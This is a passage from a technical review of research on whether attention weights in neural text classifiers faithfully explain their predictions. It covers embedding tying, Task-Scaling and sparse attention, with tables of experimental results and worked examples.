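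| IMDB | 234 | 88.3 (10.0, 13.4) | 87.1 (56.2, 43.3) | 88.3 (10.2, 14.0) | 87.5 (22.8, 26.5) |
| Anemia | 1,927 | 92.4 (21.6, 22.4) | 91.3 (31.4, 27.6) | 92.8 (19.3, 22.2) | 89.7 (35.0, 37.7) |

On IMDB, permuting the weights lowered F1 by 13.4 points in the ordinary model and 43.3 in the tied model, while tying lowered F1 with the trained weights only from 88.3 to 87.1. Tying increased both drops on all five datasets and with both kinds of attention. Concatenation made little difference except on 20 Newsgroups, which is consistent with the suspicion that the classifier can ignore the added embedding.

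The masked-word task was less reliable than tying. On IMDB with dot-product attention, permutation lowered that model's score by 18.5 points, less than the 22.9-point drop for the ordinary model. The task also reduced ordinary performance more than tying did. Its largest loss was 2.7 points, on the anemia records with additive attention, compared with 1.7 points for tying, on the same records with dot-product attention.

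With the PyTorch library's default starting values, dot-product attention always ended up with uniform weights after training, and changing those weights afterwards did not affect F1. The classifier could learn its task well without learning where to attend. Larger random starting values for the query vector q solved the problem.

Tutek and Šnajder also repeated Wiegreffe and Pinter's attempt to train a second model that copies the original's predictions with different attention. The masked-word model was harder to copy, since its predictions drifted further as the attention changed. But they put little weight on this result, because a model trained to copy another's mistakes will probably pick up similar patterns. Also, without knowing which explanations are reasonable, nobody can tell whether different attention is wrong or another good explanation.

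### A logit for each position

The weighted average of logits explains why the tied models react so strongly. If ℓₜ = θ · hₜ + d is again the logit of position t alone, then

θ · c + d = Σₜ αₜ ℓₜ

If the weights change from α to α′, the logit changes by Σₜ (αₜ′ − αₜ) ℓₜ. This change can never be larger than

TVD(α, α′) · (max ℓₜ − min ℓₜ)

so new weights matter only as far as the positions have different logits. In the example of "a dull film", the logits of the blended model span 0.6 and those of the separated model span 3.4. The shuffle in that example had a total variation distance of 0.58, so it could have moved the logit by at most about 0.35 in the blended model and 2.0 in the separated one. The actual changes were 0.30 and 1.40.

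Tutek and Šnajder plotted σ(ℓₜ) for every word of some SST reviews and found that, in an ordinary model, even neutral words can give nearly the same probability as the full text. In the tied model, neutral words stay close to 0.5 and only a few words stand out, so the prediction changes once attention moves away from those few.

The plots and the permutation test are therefore not independent evidence, because both depend on how much the logits differ. The plots do suggest, though, that a tied encoder mostly does not spread its prediction over the text, which the penalty alone would not prevent. The penalty limits the distance between a hidden state and its embedding, but the classifier can magnify a small distance. Suppose the encoder adds a vector of length 0.1 in the direction of θ to every hidden state, and θ has a length of 30. Every position's logit then rises by 3, enough to move a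 probability from 0.50 to 0.95. With δ = 10, this adds only 0.1 to the loss, while raising the probability of a correct prediction from 0.50 to 0.95 lowers the loss by 0.64.

The same pattern holds on average across the test sets. For correctly classified texts, Tutek and Šnajder calculated the average probability that a single position gives the correct label. With tying, it fell from 0.89 to 0.62 on AG News with additive attention, and from 0.63 to 0.53 on IMDB.

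AG News has the largest change of the five datasets in this average, yet its tied model loses only 3.3 points of F1 under uniform weights. Text length explains much of this. Under uniform weights, a decisive word in a 17-word SST sentence gets 6% of the attention, which may be enough to determine the prediction if the other words are neutral. In a 234-word IMDB review, it gets 0.4%. Unless longer texts contain proportionally more decisive words, the average logit over a long text ends up close to that of a neutral word. A drop in F1 can show that tying changed a model on one dataset, but it's a poor basis for comparing datasets.

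Some of the larger drops also look worse than they are, because F1 measures only how well a model finds the positive class. Under uniform weights, the tied IMDB model scores 30.9, well below the roughly 50 that coin flips would get on a balanced dataset. Nearly all reviews probably now have a logit close to zero, with a slight offset that puts most of them on the negative side, so the model is probably not worse than chance. On the anemia records, the tied model with dot-product attention falls from 91.0 to zero because it no longer identifies any positive cases.

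Attention maps also cannot show which way a word pushed the prediction, because attention weights are never negative, even when the single-position logits they average are. If the words of "charming but dull" have weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 and logits of 2, 0 and −3, the prediction is negative, but the map still highlights "charming", which pushed it toward positive. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) reports that multiplying attention weights by just the sign of the gradient made explanations considerably more faithful. In this classifier, one could show αₜ ℓₜ instead of αₜ without retraining. This product is the exact contribution of each hidden state to the logit, but it explains the role of the words only if each hidden state represents its own word.

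### Do the hidden states represent their own words?

The permutation test cannot answer this, since swapped hidden states would pass it. Tutek and Šnajder therefore estimated the mutual information between embeddings and hidden states, which measures how much one of them reveals about the other:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum requires a limited number of categories, but hidden states are continuous vectors. Following Voita and colleagues, Tutek and Šnajder selected 1,000 words and collected up to a million of their occurrences. They sorted the embeddings into 1,000 clusters of similar vectors, did the same with the hidden states, and used the cluster labels as a and b. The estimate is high if the hidden states over "awful" fall into a cluster of their own, and low if they share clusters with the hidden states over "plot" and "the".

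The table gives the estimates for the 1,000 most frequent words. The numbers in brackets are the average probability of the correct label from a single position. All the models use additive attention. Concatenation is missing because its hidden states are longer than the embeddings.

| | Ordinary | Residual | Tying | Masked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 2.32 (0.71) | 5.06 (0.69) | 4.87 (0.59) | 3.66 (0.63) |
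| AG News | 1.94 (0.89) | 5.47 (0.82) | 4.08 (0.62) | 3.85 (0.70) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1.57 (0.81) | 4.35 (0.55) | 3.99 (0.58) | 3.68 (0.51) |
| IMDB | 2.46 (0.63) | 5.00 (0.61) | 5.19 (0.53) | 3.73 (0.56) |
| Anemia | 3.71 (0.57) | 5.25 (0.55) | 4.24 (0.53) | 4.02 (0.52) |

All the changed models scored higher than the ordinary one, and the order was similar when Tutek and Šnajder drew the words at random, including rarer ones. Tying would have penalized the swap in "awful plot", and these scores suggest that similar swaps did not happen on a large scale.

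The residual model shows why this isn't enough. It has the highest mutual information on AG News, yet a single position still gives the correct label an average probability of 0.82. Its hidden states contain their own words because the formula adds them, but they also contain the classification of the full text. For a heat map to be faithful, each hidden state must contain its own word and little of the rest of the text. Tying meets these two conditions better because any large addition from the context increases the penalty.

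The estimates are rough. Geiger (2020) reviewed similar measurements in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* and argued that they often capture the geometry of the vectors, such as how tightly they cluster, rather than information in the strict sense. A network without randomness usually maps different inputs to different vectors, so an exact vector still identifies its input even after the clusters have merged. The ordinary model's low score therefore doesn't prove that it erased its words, since it may have kept them as small differences within a cluster. Voita and colleagues also warned that mutual information is hard to estimate from limited samples of such large vectors, and they used other methods for the rest of their study. The measure is also nearly circular for tying, because the penalty directly trains all the hidden states over a word to gather around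 one point.

High mutual information also doesn't show where the information came from. In the masked-word transformers, Voita and colleagues found that information about a word declined, then rose in the top two layers. They inferred that the extra information came from other words in the context. A hidden state can represent "awful" partly because the neighbouring words made "awful" likely. Attention to that state would then reflect the neighbours too.

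A more direct test would delete a word, or take the gradient at its embedding, and compare the effect with the attention weight. Tutek and Šnajder did neither. Jukić and colleagues later used gradients but did not include attention. With a bidirectional LSTM, tying raised the average Pearson correlation between gradient-based and related methods on all four datasets, including from 0.65 to 0.86 on SST and from 0.72 to 0.80 on IMDB, where the conicity penalty had lowered it. F1 fell by up to three points.

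Jukić and colleagues also found that the methods agree least on texts that a model learns easily. On SST, the average correlation was 0.24 for texts that the model classified correctly after every round of training, and 0.36 for texts whose classification changed between rounds. Tying raised these correlations to 0.57 and 0.63, which halved the gap. They suggest that an easy text contains so much evidence that small changes to any word hardly affect the output. Tutek and Šnajder had noticed something similar in their plots. When the ordinary model was uncertain about a review, its words had much the same probabilities as in the changed models. They suspect that the prediction spreads to the other positions only when the model is confident. If so, attention maps are least trustworthy for the model's most confident predictions.

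### Other recurrent networks and more layers

Tutek's doctoral thesis, *Extending the recurrent neural network model for improved compositional modelling* (2022), splits the problem into two faults. In lateral information leakage, information from neighbouring positions overpowers the word's own information. In vertical information blockage, the gates erase the word on its way from the embedding to the hidden state. Tutek measures leakage by changing the attention weights and blockage using mutual information.

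The labels describe the measurements only loosely. In the swapped "awful plot" example, each hidden state consists entirely of leaked information, but the predictions depend strongly on the weights, so the first measure finds almost no leakage. Mutual information would detect the leakage, so both measures are needed.

The thesis adds the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the correct answer (0 or 1). If uniform weights lower a positive review's predicted probability of being positive from 0.95 to 0.55, the predicted label and F1 stay the same, but the review's contribution to the Brier score rises from 0.003 to 0.203. The Brier score is useful for short texts, where changed weights often weaken a prediction without reversing it.

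Tutek tested plain recurrent networks and GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM, alongside LSTMs, with one to three layers each. The experiments also varied the distance in the penalty, with L1 tying using the sum of absolute differences instead of squared ones and elastic tying mixing the two. *Toward Practical Usage of the Attention Mechanism as a Tool for Interpretability*, a related journal article by Tutek and Šnajder (2022), reports that under changed weights, tying lowered F1 by 14 points and raised the Brier score by 0.07 on average. Plain recurrent networks had less leakage than LSTMs and GRUs to begin with, which Tutek attributes to their slower overfitting. The masked-word task again had a weaker effect, and its mutual information varied a lot between runs.

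Extra layers make the ordinary model's attention even less informative. In the 2020 experiments with additive attention, randomly shuffling the attention weights lowered the LSTM's F1 on 20 Newsgroups by 14.1 points with one layer and 5.6 with two, but had no effect with three. On IMDB, the drop shrank from 13.4 to 3.8 and then 1.4.

Tying still helped in the deeper models, but unevenly. On SST, the drop from permutation shrank only from 18.0 points with one layer to 13.9 with three. On IMDB, it shrank from 43.3 to 21.3, and the drop under uniform weights shrank from 56.2 to 7.6. The masked-word models' results were erratic. Their drop on AG News was 6.6 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 62.5 with three.

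Tying also lowered performance more in deeper models. The three-layer tied model lost 3.0 points of F1 on 20 Newsgroups compared with an ordinary model of the same depth, and the two-layer masked-word model lost 3.9. Tutek and Šnajder reused the best settings from the single-layer models, so better tuning might reduce these losses. They call the results far from conclusive. But the trend in the ordinary models is discouraging, because each added layer gives the penalty more to undo.

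### Attention on sentiment words

Tutek also checked whether attention moved towards words that people would consider relevant, using a list of 6,800 English words with a positive or negative tone. The thesis reports the attention on positive, negative and all other words as totals of about 32 per model, which is the number of texts in a batch. Dividing by the totals gives the share of attention on words from the list:

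| | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25% | 26% |
| Concatenation | 34% | 38% |
| L1 tying | 38% | 45% |
| L2 tying | 38% | 46% |
| Elastic tying | 38% | 45% |
| Masked words | 32% | 46% |

These shares are averages over the three kinds of network and the three depths. Most of the attention still goes to words outside the list, but it isn't necessarily misplaced, because a general list will miss words that express an opinion only in film reviews.

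The thesis rightly presents this as a test of plausibility, which can differ greatly from faithfulness. Concatenation raised the share on IMDB from 26% to 38%, almost two thirds of the gain from tying, and made the heat maps look more sensible. Yet in the same thesis, changing the attention weights of LSTMs and GRUs with concatenation hardly affected their predictions.

The 2020 paper draws the distinction less carefully. It defines faithful attention as attention that falls mostly on relevant words, with a hypothetical oracle deciding which words are relevant according to a human reader's judgement. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, that is plausibility. If a model calls someone a nurse because of the word "she", this definition would count a heat map that highlights "she" as unfaithful, even though the heat map would show what the model relied on.

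One of the paper's examples has the same problem. All the models labelled one SST review negative. Tutek and Šnajder attribute this to the single word "difficult" and take it as a sign that a simple LSTM misses nuance. A faithful map of that prediction has to highlight "difficult", even if a careful reader would not call the review negative because of it.

The flawed definition has a limited effect on the results, because neither the permutation test nor the mutual information estimate uses human judgements. It matters more for Tutek and Šnajder's next proposal, to evaluate attention on datasets where people have marked the relevant words. Such data can show whether a model attends to the words a person would choose, but a biased model with faithful attention should fail that test.

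Tutek and Šnajder recommend tying or the masked-word task to anyone who wants to read attention weights as an explanation, but they stress that neither is sufficient and that a single bad explanation could do harm where the decision matters. Their tasks were also easy, with only two labels. Mohankumar and colleagues showed with a context-free network that context adds little accuracy on SST and IMDB, so tying may reduce accuracy only slightly there. Where context matters more, a strong penalty would force the encoder to discard useful information. Chrysostomou and Aletras avoid this by leaving the hidden states unchanged and learning a separate weight for each word in the vocabulary.

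## Does giving each word a learned weight of its own help?

Chrysostomou and Aletras's method, Task-Scaling, multiplies each hidden state by its attention weight and by a learned score for the word at that position. The score depends only on the word, so it is the same in every text. Tutek and Šnajder instead tied hidden states to words.

Task-Scaling made one attention-based ranking of the words much more faithful, usually without lowering F1. But that ranking doesn't order words by the attention weights themselves, and heat maps of those weights improved very little.

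### A score for every word

With Task-Scaling, the context vector becomes

c = Σₜ αₜ sₜ hₜ

where sₜ is the score of the word at position t. The idea comes from bag-of-words classifiers, which ignore word order and give each word in the vocabulary a single weight. Such models are easy to interpret, and Chrysostomou and Aletras hoped that a similar weight would make the context vector depend less on mixed information from the context.

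They compute the score in three ways. The linear variant learns one number kₜ for each word, multiplies the word's embedding by it and adds up the entries. The feature-wise variant learns a separate number for each entry of the embedding:

linear: sₜ = kₜ Σⱼ eₜⱼ

feature-wise: sₜ = Σⱼ kₜⱼ eₜⱼ

Suppose the embedding of "dull" is (0.5, −0.2, 0.7). If the linear variant has learned kₜ = 3, the scaled embedding is (1.5, −0.6, 2.1), and its entries add up to a score of 3.0. The feature-wise variant multiplies each entry by its own number, and could reach the same score with (2, −3, 2), since 1.0 + 0.6 + 1.4 = 3.0. The convolutional variant scales the embedding as the linear one does, then passes it through a small convolutional layer before summing. This layer combines the entries of one embedding at a time, so it adds no context from other words.

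The embeddings stay fixed during training, so every variant ends up with one number per word. The linear and feature-wise variants can represent practically the same scores and differ mainly in how easily they learn those scores. With SST's 13,686-word vocabulary and 300-dimensional embeddings, the linear variant adds 13,686 parameters, the convolutional one about 18,000 and the feature-wise one about 4.1 million.

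On IMDB, the words with the most extreme values of kₜ include "excellent", "waste" and "perfect", as one would hope. The signs are harder to interpret. In the tweets about drug side effects, "withdrawal" has a negative value and "sick" a positive one. Chrysostomou and Aletras suspect that this reflects complex relationships between words and labels. A simpler explanation may be that a word's score has the opposite sign to kₜ when the entries of its embedding have a negative sum. The sign of the score does not show which label the word supports either, because that also depends on the hidden state.

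### Three ways to rank the words

The scores can be negative and do not have to add up to 1, so the context vector is no longer a weighted average. An attention weight of 0.4 no longer means that a hidden state makes up 40% of the mixture, which affects the choice of explanation.

Chrysostomou and Aletras compare three rankings that Serrano and Smith had used: the attention weight αₜ, the gradient of the prediction with respect to that weight, and the product of the two. If p is the probability of the predicted label, the gradient in a two-label classifier is

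∂p/∂αₜ = ± ŷ(1 − ŷ) sₜ (θ · hₜ)

with a plus sign if the prediction is positive and a minus sign if it is negative. The product is therefore

αₜ ∂p/∂αₜ = ± ŷ(1 − ŷ) αₜ sₜ (θ · hₜ)

The factor ŷ(1 − ŷ) is the same for every position, so it does not affect their ranking. The rest of the expression is the exact contribution of position t to the logit, including the word score. The raw attention weight leaves out the word score because it comes from a softmax over numbers that depend only on the hidden states.

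The following example uses the blended model's hidden states for "a dull film", again with θ = (−2, 1) and d = 0. The attention weights and word scores are invented.

| | a | dull | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight αₜ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Word score sₜ | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| θ · hₜ | −1.7 | −2.3 | −2.0 |
| Contribution to the logit | −0.05 | −2.07 | −0.16 |
| Gradient | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
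| Product | 0.004 | 0.174 | 0.013 |

The logit is −2.28 and ŷ is 0.09, so the model confidently predicts "negative". The gradient and the product both rank "dull" first by a wide margin, but a heat map of the attention weights would show "film" in the darkest colour. Erasing the hidden state of "film" and rescaling the other weights lowers ŷ to 0.03, making the model even more confident. Doing the same to "dull" raises ŷ to 0.43.

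### Fewer words to remove, by one ranking

The experiments combine five encoders, two kinds of attention and five datasets. The encoders are an LSTM, a GRU, a convolutional network, a context-free MLP and BERT, a large transformer already trained on general text. BERT has its own attention layers, but here it only supplies the hidden states for a separate attention layer on top. The datasets are SST, IMDB, AG News, the side-effect tweets and the anemia records. Chrysostomou and Aletras trained each model three times.

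The tests delete words from the input, so they can detect when a model stores information about "awful" in the hidden state at the position of "plot". Task-Scaling does not directly penalize this.

The table gives averages over all encoders and datasets, first without scaling and then with the linear variant. For a faithful ranking, the percentage should be high and the fraction low.

| | Decisions flipped by removing the top word | Fraction of words removed before a flip |
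|---|---|---|
| Additive attention, raw weight | 8.4% → 7.3% | 0.44 → 0.39 |
| Additive attention, gradient | 8.2% → 10.2% | 0.36 → 0.21 |
| Additive attention, product | 11.7% → 14.0% | 0.32 → 0.17 |
| Dot-product attention, raw weight | 5.4% → 4.3% | 0.60 → 0.52 |
| Dot-product attention, gradient | 6.9% → 10.9% | 0.42 → 0.22 |
| Dot-product attention, product | 8.2% → 11.8% | 0.41 → 0.21 |

When words are ranked by the product, the fraction falls by almost half with either kind of attention. The difference is clearest in long texts such as the anemia records, where it takes about 220 deletions to flip an ordinary model's decision and about 44 to flip a scaled model's.

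Chrysostomou and Aletras report that with Task-Scaling, the top-ranked word flipped more decisions in 12 of 18 comparisons, which cover three variants, three rankings and two kinds of attention. The six exceptions were the comparisons that rank words by raw attention weight. With the linear variant, the word with the highest attention weight became less decisive for four of the five encoders (all but BERT) and on four of the five datasets (all but the tweets). The fraction of words needed to flip a decision fell only from 0.44 to 0.39 and from 0.60 to 0.52, and on SST it rose from 0.45 to 0.49.

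### Faithful weights or a better score?

The raw weights are probably weak because the model can now represent a word's importance in two places, its attention weight and its word score. In the example, attention weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 with word scores of 0.15, 1.5 and 0.4 would give the same products αₜ sₜ and therefore the same prediction, but the heat map would highlight "dull" instead of "film". Both versions have the same prediction loss, so minimizing that loss does not favor the one with the better map.

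The gradient-only results also suggest that the attention weight contributes little to the improved ranking. In scaled models with dot-product attention, ranking by the gradient alone requires a fraction of 0.22, and ranking by the product requires 0.21. With additive attention, the fractions are 0.21 and 0.17. None of the three rankings uses the word score alone, so the results don't show how well it ranks words without attention.

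Still, Task-Scaling must have changed the model itself, because the product ranking improved while its formula stayed the same. The scaled models' decisions may now rest on fewer words, which the product identifies, or the models may be more fragile, so that their decisions flip sooner whatever order the words are removed in. A random ranking would help to separate these explanations, but the main results do not include one. Ranking by raw weight is a rough substitute. If the models had simply become more fragile, removing words in that order should also have flipped decisions much sooner, and it did not.

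Task-Scaling seems to have made the model easier to explain without making its attention weights a faithful explanation. Someone who trains a scaled model and then plots the usual heat map of attention weights would get almost none of the benefit.

### F1 by encoder

The next table again compares unscaled models with the linear variant. The F1 figures are averages over the five datasets and both kinds of attention.

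| | Fraction removed, raw weight | Fraction removed, product | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.41 → 0.43 | 0.17 → 0.15 | 82.8 → 83.8 |
| Convolutional | 0.45 → 0.47 | 0.27 → 0.16 | 82.9 → 84.2 |
| LSTM | 0.56 → 0.48 | 0.44 → 0.20 | 83.7 → 84.2 |
| GRU | 0.57 → 0.45 | 0.43 → 0.16 | 83.9 → 84.3 |
| BERT | 0.59 → 0.46 | 0.52 → 0.29 | 88.0 → 87.0 |

The product ranking improved most for encoders that mix in a lot of context, and hardly at all for the MLP, which mixes in none. Task-Scaling brought the LSTM and GRU close to the level that the MLP had reached without it. On these datasets, using the unscaled MLP instead of the LSTM or GRU lowers F1 by only about one point. The experiments therefore can't show what would happen to these encoders on a task that really requires context, such as the bAbI questions, which Chrysostomou and Aletras did not use.

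BERT is the only encoder whose average F1 fell. On SST with dot-product attention, its F1 dropped from 0.91 to 0.89 with the linear variant and to 0.85 with the feature-wise one. On the tweets, F1 fell by one to three points. On IMDB and AG News, it hardly changed.

The convolutional variant kept BERT's F1 on SST at 0.91, but it did not improve the explanations. Averaged over the datasets, the fraction that BERT needed under the product ranking rose from 0.52 to 0.57. Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest that BERT's embeddings contain too much duplicate information for this variant to work. With BERT, no variant both improved the product ranking and fully preserved F1.

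### Comparison with other explanation methods

Chrysostomou and Aletras also compared the product ranking with three methods that do not use attention weights: word omission (a form of leave-one-out), input-times-gradient (each embedding times its gradient) and integrated gradients. The product ranking needed fewer deletions than any of the three in 40 of 50 settings and did about as well in another five.

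This comparison favours Task-Scaling because it tests the product ranking on a scaled model and the other methods on an unscaled one, which mixes the effect of the new ranking with that of the new model. An appendix to the paper tests the other methods on the scaled models too, and most of the advantage disappears. On the same model, the product ranking beats the best of the three other methods in 27 settings, ties in 18 and loses in five, based on the published figures to two decimals.

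Integrated gradients come especially close to the product on scaled models, where they need an average fraction of 0.20 with additive attention and 0.22 with dot-product attention, compared with 0.17 and 0.21 for the product. On unscaled models, they need 0.35 and 0.32. Four of the product's five losses are with dot-product attention, and three of those involve BERT. With BERT and dot-product attention on SST, for example, word omission needs 0.35 and the product needs 0.55.

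The product's practical advantage is that it takes one gradient calculation per text, whereas word omission runs the model once for every word and integrated gradients need many gradient calculations. But the comparison on equal terms suggests that several explanation methods could give similar results after retraining with Task-Scaling.

### Revised results and transformers' own attention

Chrysostomou's doctoral thesis, *Model Interpretability for Natural Language Processing Applications*, gives revised figures for the same experiments, with smaller gains. When words are ranked by the product, the fraction falls from 0.32 to 0.20 with additive attention and from 0.37 to 0.22 with dot-product attention. When they are ranked by the raw weight, it falls only from 0.52 to 0.48 and from 0.60 to 0.58, respectively. Removing the word with the highest raw weight again flips fewer decisions than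 before, with all three variants and both kinds of attention.

The thesis also gives the largest loss of F1 as two points, but its table shows BERT dropping six points on SST with the feature-wise variant.

Another experiment in the thesis is more encouraging for raw weights. Chrysostomou used the linear variant to scale the final hidden states of BERT and two related transformers. He ranked words by the models' own last-layer attention instead of adding a separate attention layer. The fraction of words that had to be removed to flip the prediction then fell from 0.55 to 0.45 on SST, from 0.25 to 0.15 on abstracts of medical trials and from 0.40 to 0.23 on a reading-comprehension task. It barely changed on a four-topic version of AG News and did not change on a set of sentiment-labelled tweets.

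A random ranking needs between 0.44 and 0.67 on these datasets, so the scaled models' attention clearly beats chance. But the thesis doesn't give separate random figures for the ordinary and scaled models, only one per dataset, so the scaled models' predictions may simply be easier to flip. Task-Scaling also did not combine well with the salience targets for attention that *Enjoy the Salience* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) proposes. With both methods, the fraction for the reading-comprehension task rose to 0.47, slightly worse than random.

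## Does sparse attention show which words mattered?

Softmax gives every position some weight, so attention over a long review always includes words that seem unrelated to the label. Sparse attention replaces softmax with a function that can set many weights to exactly zero. The heat map then highlights only a few words, and accuracy hardly changes.

But a weight of zero shows only that the classifier did not use the hidden state at a word's position. Other hidden states may still contain information about that word.

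### Sparsemax

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed a function that starts from the same scores as softmax and chooses the weights closest to them:

sparsemax(u) = argmin ‖p − u‖²

Here u is the vector of scores, and p can be any vector in the probability simplex, the set of vectors whose entries are at least zero and add up to 1. With three positions, the simplex is a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and sparsemax finds the point of the triangle nearest to u. At least one weight is zero if this point lies on an edge, and two are zero if it is a corner. Softmax always gives a point strictly inside the triangle, where every weight is above zero.

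The nearest point is easy to compute, because the solution subtracts the same threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

αₜ = max(0, uₜ − τ)

To find τ, we sort the scores from highest to lowest, call them u₍₁₎, u₍₂₎ and so on, and look for the largest k that satisfies

1 + k u₍ₖ₎ > u₍₁₎ + … + u₍ₖ₎

This k is the number of positions that keep some weight, and the threshold is

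τ = (u₍₁₎ + … + u₍ₖ₎ − 1) / k

Suppose the scores are 1.0, 0.6 and −0.2. The condition holds for k = 1 (2.0 > 1.0) and k = 2 (2.2 > 1.6), but not for k = 3 (0.4 < 1.4). So k is 2, τ is (1.6 − 1) / 2 = 0.3, and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Softmax would give 0.51, 0.34 and 0.15.

A small change to a score below the threshold does not affect any of the weights, so the output's derivative with respect to the hidden state at that position is exactly zero. This matters for some of the tests below.

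### Controlling the number of zeros

Sparsemax has no setting for how sparse the weights should be. Two later functions add one.

Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, introduced entmax, a family of functions that runs from softmax to sparsemax. With a parameter r greater than 1, the weights are

αₜ = max(0, (r − 1) uₜ − τ)^(1/(r − 1))

where τ again makes them add up to 1. Sparsemax is the case r = 2, and the weights approach those of softmax as r approaches 1. The usual choice is r = 1.5, for which Peters and colleagues found an exact algorithm that also relies on sorting. With two positions, sparsemax gives all the weight to the higher score once the gap reaches 1, while 1.5-entmax does so at a gap of 2.

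Sparsegen, from Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018), in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*, adds a term to the sparsemax objective. In its simplest form, it is

sparsegen(u; λ) = argmin (‖p − u‖² − λ‖p‖²)

where λ is less than 1 and has nothing to do with the conicity penalty. If λ is positive, the extra term rewards uneven weights, since (1, 0, 0) has a squared length of 1 and three equal weights have a squared length of only 1/3. Laha and colleagues show that the result is the same as applying sparsemax to rescaled scores:

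sparsegen(u; λ) = sparsemax(u / (1 − λ))

As λ approaches 1, the division magnifies the gaps between the scores and more weights become zero. The table shows this for the example scores.

| | Score 1.0 | Score 0.6 | Score −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Sparsegen, λ = −4 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Sparsemax (sparsegen, λ = 0) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
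| Sparsegen, λ = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Sparsegen, λ = 0.7 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

### The case for fewer weights

The most obvious advantage of sparse attention is that people can take in a short list of words more easily than 200 words shaded by weight. In Peters and colleagues' experiments on translating German into English, models gave nonzero attention to an average of 24.25 source positions with softmax, 5.55 with 1.5-entmax and 3.75 with sparsemax.

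Martins and Astudillo give four examples from SNLI. In one, the first sentence describes a boy on a camel and the second states that a boy is riding an animal. Sparsemax selects "rides", "on" and "camel" from the first sentence, roughly the words a person would pick. They call such selections more interpretable, but they did not test whether the selected words caused the predictions.

Exact zeros also remove an ambiguity about small weights. Suppose softmax gives 180 words of a 200-word review a weight of 0.002 each. None of them would stand out on a heat map, but together they receive 36% of the attention. With sparse attention, the highlighted positions account for the entire context vector.

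A hidden state can still represent the wrong word when attention is sparse. In the earlier "awful plot" example, the encoder stored each word in the other word's position, and softmax gave "awful" a weight of 0.1 and "plot" 0.9. The scores behind these weights differ by 2.2, so sparsemax would give all the attention to "plot" and none to "awful", even though the model would still predict "negative" only because of "awful".

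### How many words influence a hidden state?

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested whether this kind of problem undermines sparse attention in practice. They used the IMDB, SST and 20 Newsgroups datasets, each with two labels. Their two encoders were a bidirectional LSTM with additive attention and a small two-layer transformer with dot-product attention.

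They first measured how many words influence each hidden state. For the hidden state hₛ and the word at position t, they took the derivative of the length of hₛ with respect to the embedding eₜ. They then scaled the sizes of these derivatives so that they added up to 1 over the T words. If rₜ is the resulting share of word t, the normalized entropy is

H = −(Σₜ rₜ log rₜ) / log T

It is 0 if one word has all the influence and 1 if all words have equal influence. The table gives the averages.

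| | IMDB | 20 Newsgroups | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| LSTM, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

Meister and colleagues conclude that the relationship between words and hidden states is far from one-to-one with either kind of attention. In a 200-word review, the entropy would be 0.72 if about 45 words had equal influence and the rest had none.

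However, the entropy can be similar when one word dominates. If one word has 40% of the influence and the other 199 share the rest equally, the entropy is 0.73. The entropy also doesn't depend on which word has the most influence, so it can't distinguish a hidden state that mainly represents its own word from one that mainly represents a neighbour. It shows that the hidden states contain a lot of context, but not that a heat map would highlight the wrong words.

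Meister and colleagues also suggest that sparse attention may lead the encoder to mix in more context. The table does not support this, since entropy was lower with sparsemax in five of the six comparisons. Most of the differences are small compared with the standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.12.

They also support this suggestion by repeating the 2019 experiments with substitute attention. When they kept a trained LSTM fixed and moved its attention far from the original weights, accuracy on IMDB fell from 0.90 to 0.76. When they trained a new model with attention equally far from the original weights, accuracy stayed at 0.90, presumably because the new encoder had moved the useful information to other hidden states. This shows that an encoder can adapt to unusual attention, but not that sparse attention makes it spread information more widely.

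### Does attention agree with the importance of words?

Meister and colleagues then compared the attention weights with two measures of importance, the size of the gradient and the change in the output after leaving out one item. They applied both measures to the input words and to the hidden states. The table gives the average rank correlations with attention, first for the gradient and then for leave-one-out.

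| | IMDB | 20 Newsgroups | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input words** | | | |
| LSTM, softmax | 0.36, 0.31 | 0.24, 0.17 | 0.25, 0.35 |
| LSTM, sparsemax | 0.31, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.23 | 0.45, 0.34 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.67, 0.20 | 0.54, 0.05 | 0.72, 0.33 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.44, 0.21 | 0.47, 0.14 | 0.67, 0.30 |
| **Hidden states** | | | |
| LSTM, softmax | 0.77, 0.79 | 0.78, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.49 |
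| LSTM, sparsemax | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.97, 0.98 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76, 0.10 | 0.62, 0.05 | 0.89, 0.16 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.92, 0.19 | 0.76, 0.15 | 0.88, 0.25 |

With the LSTM, sparsemax attention matches the importance of the hidden states almost perfectly, but its correlation with the importance of the words is at most 0.45. This contrast is the paper's main evidence that sparse attention may identify influential hidden states but not influential words.

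The near-perfect match partly results from how sparsemax works. A hidden state with zero weight contributes nothing to the context vector and has a gradient of exactly zero, so in a long text most positions are zero in both rankings. The transformer's leave-one-out correlations are only 0.15 to 0.25, which is harder to explain because removing a state with zero weight should not change the output.

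The low correlations with word importance also have a partly mechanical cause. Meister and colleagues used a version of Kendall's τ that adjusts for ties:

τ_b = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / √((N − Nₐ)(N − N_g))

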